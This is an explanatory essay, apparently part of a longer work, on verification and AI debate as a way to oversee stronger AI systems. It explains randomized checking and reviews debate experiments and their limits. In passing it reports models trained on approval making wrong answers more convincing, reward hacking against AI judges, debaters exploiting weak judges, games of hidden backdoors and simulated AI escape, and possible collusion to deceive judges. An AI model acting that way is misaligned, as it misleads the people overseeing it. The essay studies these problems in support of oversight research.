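When judges make the same mistakes, adding more judges helps very little on hard questions. Another approach is to give a single judge a better way to check. In parts of mathematics, a verifier can catch a wrong answer from a far more powerful computer with a small fraction of the work needed to find the right one. Debate is an attempt to do something similar for questions in ordinary language.

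### Checking a product by tossing coins

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Suppose a program claims that multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives matrix C, and each has n rows and n columns. Repeating the calculation by the ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper check. The verifier tosses a coin n times to make a column r of zeros and ones, and tests whether

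$$A(Br) = Cr$$

If C is right, the two sides are always equal. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes only n² multiplications, so the whole check takes about 3n². Here is a small example in which the program has put 51 where the answer should be 50:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 51 \end{pmatrix}$$

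If the coins give r = (0, 1), the left side is (22, 50) and the right side is (22, 51), so the verifier catches the mistake. If they give (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43) and the verifier misses it.

The check never misses an error more than half the time. Take a row of C that contains a mistake, and let d₁ to d_n be the differences between the true entries and the claimed ones. The verifier can miss the mistake only if

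$$d_1 r_1 + d_2 r_2 + \dots + d_n r_n = 0$$

Suppose d_k is not zero. No matter how the other coins land, changing r_k from 0 to 1 changes the sum by d_k, so at most one of the two values makes the sum zero. The chance that 20 independent checks all miss the error is therefore at most (1/2)²⁰, less than one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the 20 checks take about six billion multiplications instead of a trillion.

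This guarantee holds however the program found C, even if it was designed to cheat, as long as it commits to C before the verifier tosses the coins. If the program could predict that the coins would give (1, 0), it could put any error in the second column without being detected.

### Program checking and interactive proofs

In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed this idea into a general method called program checking. The checker tests one answer from a program, and may run the program on other inputs to do so. If the program is right on every input, the checker must accept the answer. If the answer being tested is wrong, the checker must, with high probability, report a fault.

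Suppose a program decides whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. If it says they are the same, the checker uses further questions to work out which point matches which, then confirms the match directly. If it says they are different, the checker secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels and asks whether the result is the same as the first network. A correct program always gets this right. But if the two networks are really the same, the program can't tell which one was shuffled and can only guess. It has less than one chance in a million of guessing right 20 times in a row.

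In an interactive proof, a verifier questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and can adapt its answers. A colour-blind man can act as the verifier when a friend claims that two balls have different colours. He hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or leaves them, and asks the friend whether he swapped them. Because he remembers what he did, he can verify a difference that he can't see. He therefore avoids the limit that Mahran's theory sets for an evaluator who relies on looking.

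Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an extremely long time. But these proofs require a precise definition of a right answer and a mathematical relation connecting the answer to things the verifier can check. Nobody has either for judging whether an essay is good or a research project is worth funding.

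### Is checking generally easier than producing?

Some researchers think that checking work is easier than producing it in most subjects, even without a mathematical guarantee. Jan Leike defends this view in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), an essay about OpenAI's plan to have AI systems do safety research that people would evaluate. He points out that buyers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, uses the example of Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check.

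Leike's most relevant example is peer review. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Separate committees still agree 77 per cent of the time on whether to accept a paper, but two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Their agreement also doesn't show that the accepted papers are correct.

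John Wentworth, who also writes on AI safety, disagrees in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Wentworth objects that NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture doesn't apply to problems whose solutions are hard to check. His counterexample is a program that eventually stops. Writing one is easy, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it stops.

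Commenters replied that if it isn't obvious that a program stops, the customer can send it back or demand a proof. This is a good answer when the supplier can provide a proof or a program that is easier to check. It doesn't help with a correct solution that nobody knows how to make easy to check, such as a proof that specialists can't follow.

Leike accepts that checking is sometimes harder than doing. For example, it is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a signature is genuine. If code might be malicious and nobody dares to run it, he thinks rewriting it could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth attributes much of his disagreement with the AI researcher Paul Christiano to their different views on how easy checking is. If checking is generally easy, people can safely delegate a great deal of work.

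Much of the dispute disappears if we separate confirming a fault that someone has pointed out, which is usually easy, from confirming that a program has no faults, which is far harder. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that he would find it hard to spot the subtle bugs in a large program, but much easier to judge whether a bug that a model had pointed out was real. People who want to rely on the program, however, need to know that it has no faults. When a reviewer has no more reported faults to check, the program may have no others, or whoever was looking for them may have missed some.

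### How debate is supposed to work

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using debate to find mistakes in an AI system's answers. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. A judge who knows less than either system decides which is right.

Suppose two AI systems disagree about the total of a million receipts, and the judge has time to read only one. The first system states a total and gives a subtotal for each half of the pile. The judge checks that the subtotals add up to the total. If they do and the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must also be wrong. The second system names that half, and the first splits it again. After 20 rounds a single receipt is left, and the judge compares it with the amount the first system claimed. If the second system had challenged a correct total, the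 receipt would match and the challenge would fail. If only one receipt were false, a judge who picked halves at random would have about a one in a million chance of finding it.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the theoretical result behind the proposal. If both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can settle any question in the large class that Shamir's theorem covers. The second debater directs the judge to the error, as coin tosses do in Freivalds' check.

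Debate depends on the honest debater finding the faulty step in the opponent's argument. In a long argument, a debater might be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to say which step fails. Researchers call such an argument obfuscated, and some later theoretical work on debate has tried to deal with the problem. Arguments in ordinary language also rarely split neatly into parts. In most experiments, the judge reads everything both sides have written and then decides.

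### Judges who had not read the story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, created a gap between judge and debaters by letting only the debaters read the text, a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. Each debater made three arguments of up to 150 words and could include quotations, which software checked against the story. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

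| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | About 89% or more |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The human judges did nearly as well as people who had read the story. They also knew fairly well when to trust their decisions. In ordinary debates, they were at least 75 per cent confident in 65 per cent of their judgements, and 94 per cent of those were right. Letting them ask the debaters questions made no difference. When they chose wrongly, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued badly or picked a poor quotation, so better debaters might have raised their accuracy.

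But the result depended heavily on the quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out. The judges also lacked only information, and could understand the crucial sentence once somebody quoted it, whereas a person who lacks the training to follow a proof gains little from seeing the crucial step.

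### When wrong answers become more convincing

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the systems were. They generated up to 16 versions of an argument and had another model choose the one a judge would find most convincing. This made the judge more accurate with two debaters, because it helped the side with the right answer more, but less accurate with one adviser. Selection improved the adviser's arguments for wrong answers more than its arguments for right ones, and no opponent rebutted them.

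This matters because developers commonly train models on human approval. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that such training made a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people evaluating them. A simple calculation shows how this could mislead a tester. Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time, and evaluators approve 90 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is

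$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 78\%$$

If training leaves the model's accuracy unchanged but evaluators now approve 60 per cent of its wrong answers, the approval rate rises six points to 84 per cent. The share of approved answers that are right falls from 92 to 86 per cent, even though the higher approval rate makes the model appear to have improved.

A test that relies on human approval can therefore fail even if the evaluators are as careful as before. The grandmasters in Manheim's chess example gave good moves low marks because they didn't understand them, whereas these evaluators give bad answers high marks because training has favoured flaws they don't notice.

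Developers can also train models to debate. When an AI judge scores a model's answers during training, the model may learn to earn higher scores without getting more answers right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports experiments in which adding a second debater as a critic seems to reduce this problem. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately weakened the judge so that it couldn't solve the problems alone. Training with this judge, a critic and a reply to the critic achieved almost the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and a critic. Adding the reply brought no improvement with the standard judge.

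Even with a second debater, models can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Wells and colleagues, also in 2026, found this when they trained debaters with a weaker judge, although the training did raise accuracy on mathematics.

### Mixed results when nothing is hidden

The evidence for debate was uneven even before Khan and colleagues' study. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this evidence. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about stories. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no information that the judge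 lacked.

Carro and colleagues then ran their own experiments without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. One pair concerned whether American policy in the 1970s had limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued, one for each statement, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The human judges were members of the public, and about half started with a false belief about the general subject. The AI judges in the table were not given such a belief.

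| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People who heard a debate became 16 points more accurate, whereas those who heard a single adviser went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The debate figures match 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the debate and 53 after it, which puts accuracy after the debate somewhere between about 47 and 68 per cent. Tossing a coin would give 50 per cent, so although the debates corrected some false beliefs, they may have left the judges little better than chance.

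Gemma, a small model and one of the weakest judges in the study, went from fairly accurate to no better than guessing after reading debates. Its accuracy fell more than any other judge's, although debate should help weak judges. Reading two plausible arguments can evidently lead a judge to wrong answers on questions it would have answered correctly alone.

Carro and colleagues also found that when groups of people voted after a debate, with confident votes counting for more, their accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further. In panels of three copies of one AI model, a judge who was the only one with the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while a judge who was the only one with the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges corrected a wrong answer more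 often than they gave up a right one. This fits the evidence that copies of a model share their errors.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation for the uneven results. It used programming and logic tasks for which a program could establish the right answer. One model proposed an answer, another criticised it and a weaker model judged. Debate helped if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Three of the five combinations of models met both conditions. In the other two, the judge checked much less once a critic was involved, and debate had no effect.

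In the same experiments, most of the benefit came from a single independent criticism, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This fits the distinction between finding a fault and confirming one, because once a good criticism has identified a fault, the judge only has to confirm it. Using a single criticism also makes the method less work, though extra rounds may still help judges who can't solve the problem alone, like the weakened judge in the training experiment.

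### As the gap grows

To help with systems far beyond human ability, debate has to work across a large gap in ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight depends on the size of that gap. They took each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences, as a measure of its general ability. They then had the models play one another in four games, including debate, and rated each model separately as overseer and as the system under oversight. They fitted straight lines to these ratings to estimate the result for any two levels of ability.

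The researchers allowed for oversight in steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. At a gap of 400 points, where people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91 per cent of the time, they estimated these chances of success:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer | 51.7% |
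| Mafia | Identify a player who is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw that the other model hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest estimate mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. All four estimates fall as the gap grows, and the one for debate approaches 50 per cent.

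However, these figures come from the fitted lines, not from counting results at that gap. In the backdoor game, even the strongest attackers succeeded barely more than 50 per cent of the time against the weakest overseers, which is hard to reconcile with the estimated 90 per cent. The debates on the main set of questions were also more encouraging than the estimate, because better judges were more accurate while better debaters were no better at fooling them. Engels and colleagues assumed that their debaters were real opponents, and they warn that advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

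### The experimenters know the answers

In all these experiments, the researchers could count the judges' mistakes because they had an answer key. Khan and colleagues had the stories, Carro and colleagues had looked up the facts, and a program marked the logic tasks. The judges were weak only because the researchers chose weak judges or kept something from them. For an output beyond human judgement, nobody has an answer key, so researchers cannot count how often the judge is wrong and can only infer that debate still works.

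Burden describes the general problem as one of external validity, which is how far a result holds outside the conditions of the study. A dog would score zero on an intelligence test that works well on people, partly because it can't read. The score would not show how intelligent the dog is, however carefully researchers had validated the test on people.

Defenders of these experiments can reply that the experiments are meant to measure how often judges go wrong when they use debate, so that people know how far to trust them on other questions. They are not meant to establish whether a model can answer questions about a science-fiction story. Shopkeepers similarly test their scales with known weights before weighing anything else.

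The reply is right about what the experiments are for, but the judge's error rates have to carry over to the new questions. Suppose a judge accepts a share a of a system's right answers and a share b of its wrong ones. If the judge accepts a share m overall, the system's true accuracy s follows from

$$m = as + b(1-s) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s = \frac{m-b}{a-b}$$

Suppose the judge accepts 88 per cent of right answers and 12 per cent of wrong ones on questions with known answers. If those rates also hold on questions that nobody can check, and the judge accepts 55 per cent of the answers to them, the system is right on about 57 per cent. But these questions are probably harder to judge. If the judge accepts only 60 per cent of right answers to them and 40 per cent of wrong ones, the same 55 per cent implies that the system is right on 75 per cent. The closer the judge's acceptance rates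 for right and wrong answers are, the less we can infer about the system's accuracy, and if they are equal we can infer nothing.

People trust scales with loads heavier than any test weight only if they understand how the mechanism behaves under those loads. Freivalds' check offers a stronger basis for trust, a proof that the chance of missing an error is the same however powerful the program is. The debate theorem gives a comparable guarantee only if the debaters play perfectly and the judge can reliably decide the last small point. Khan and colleagues' debaters often argued badly, and Gemma's results show that a judge can do worse after hearing both sides.

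So far, the benefits of debate have weakened as experiments have come closer to the intended use, which makes the results less safe to extend. Judges gained 28 points when the decisive evidence was a quotation they could read. The gains were smaller or inconsistent when the debaters had no hidden text and were only more capable than the judge. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the weaker results to this change alone. The two conditions from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* don't settle whether the results extend to the intended use either, because a tester needs an answer key to find out whether the critic is better than the judge.

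Researchers could run debates on questions that nobody can answer yet but that will have an answer later. Judges might decide between two forecasts before the event, or between two claims about an open mathematical problem before anyone has a formal proof. Comparing their decisions with the eventual answers would show how well debate works on questions that even the experimenters could not answer at the time. Such a study would still have to leave out questions that never get an answer, like the one about the drug in Manheim's example.
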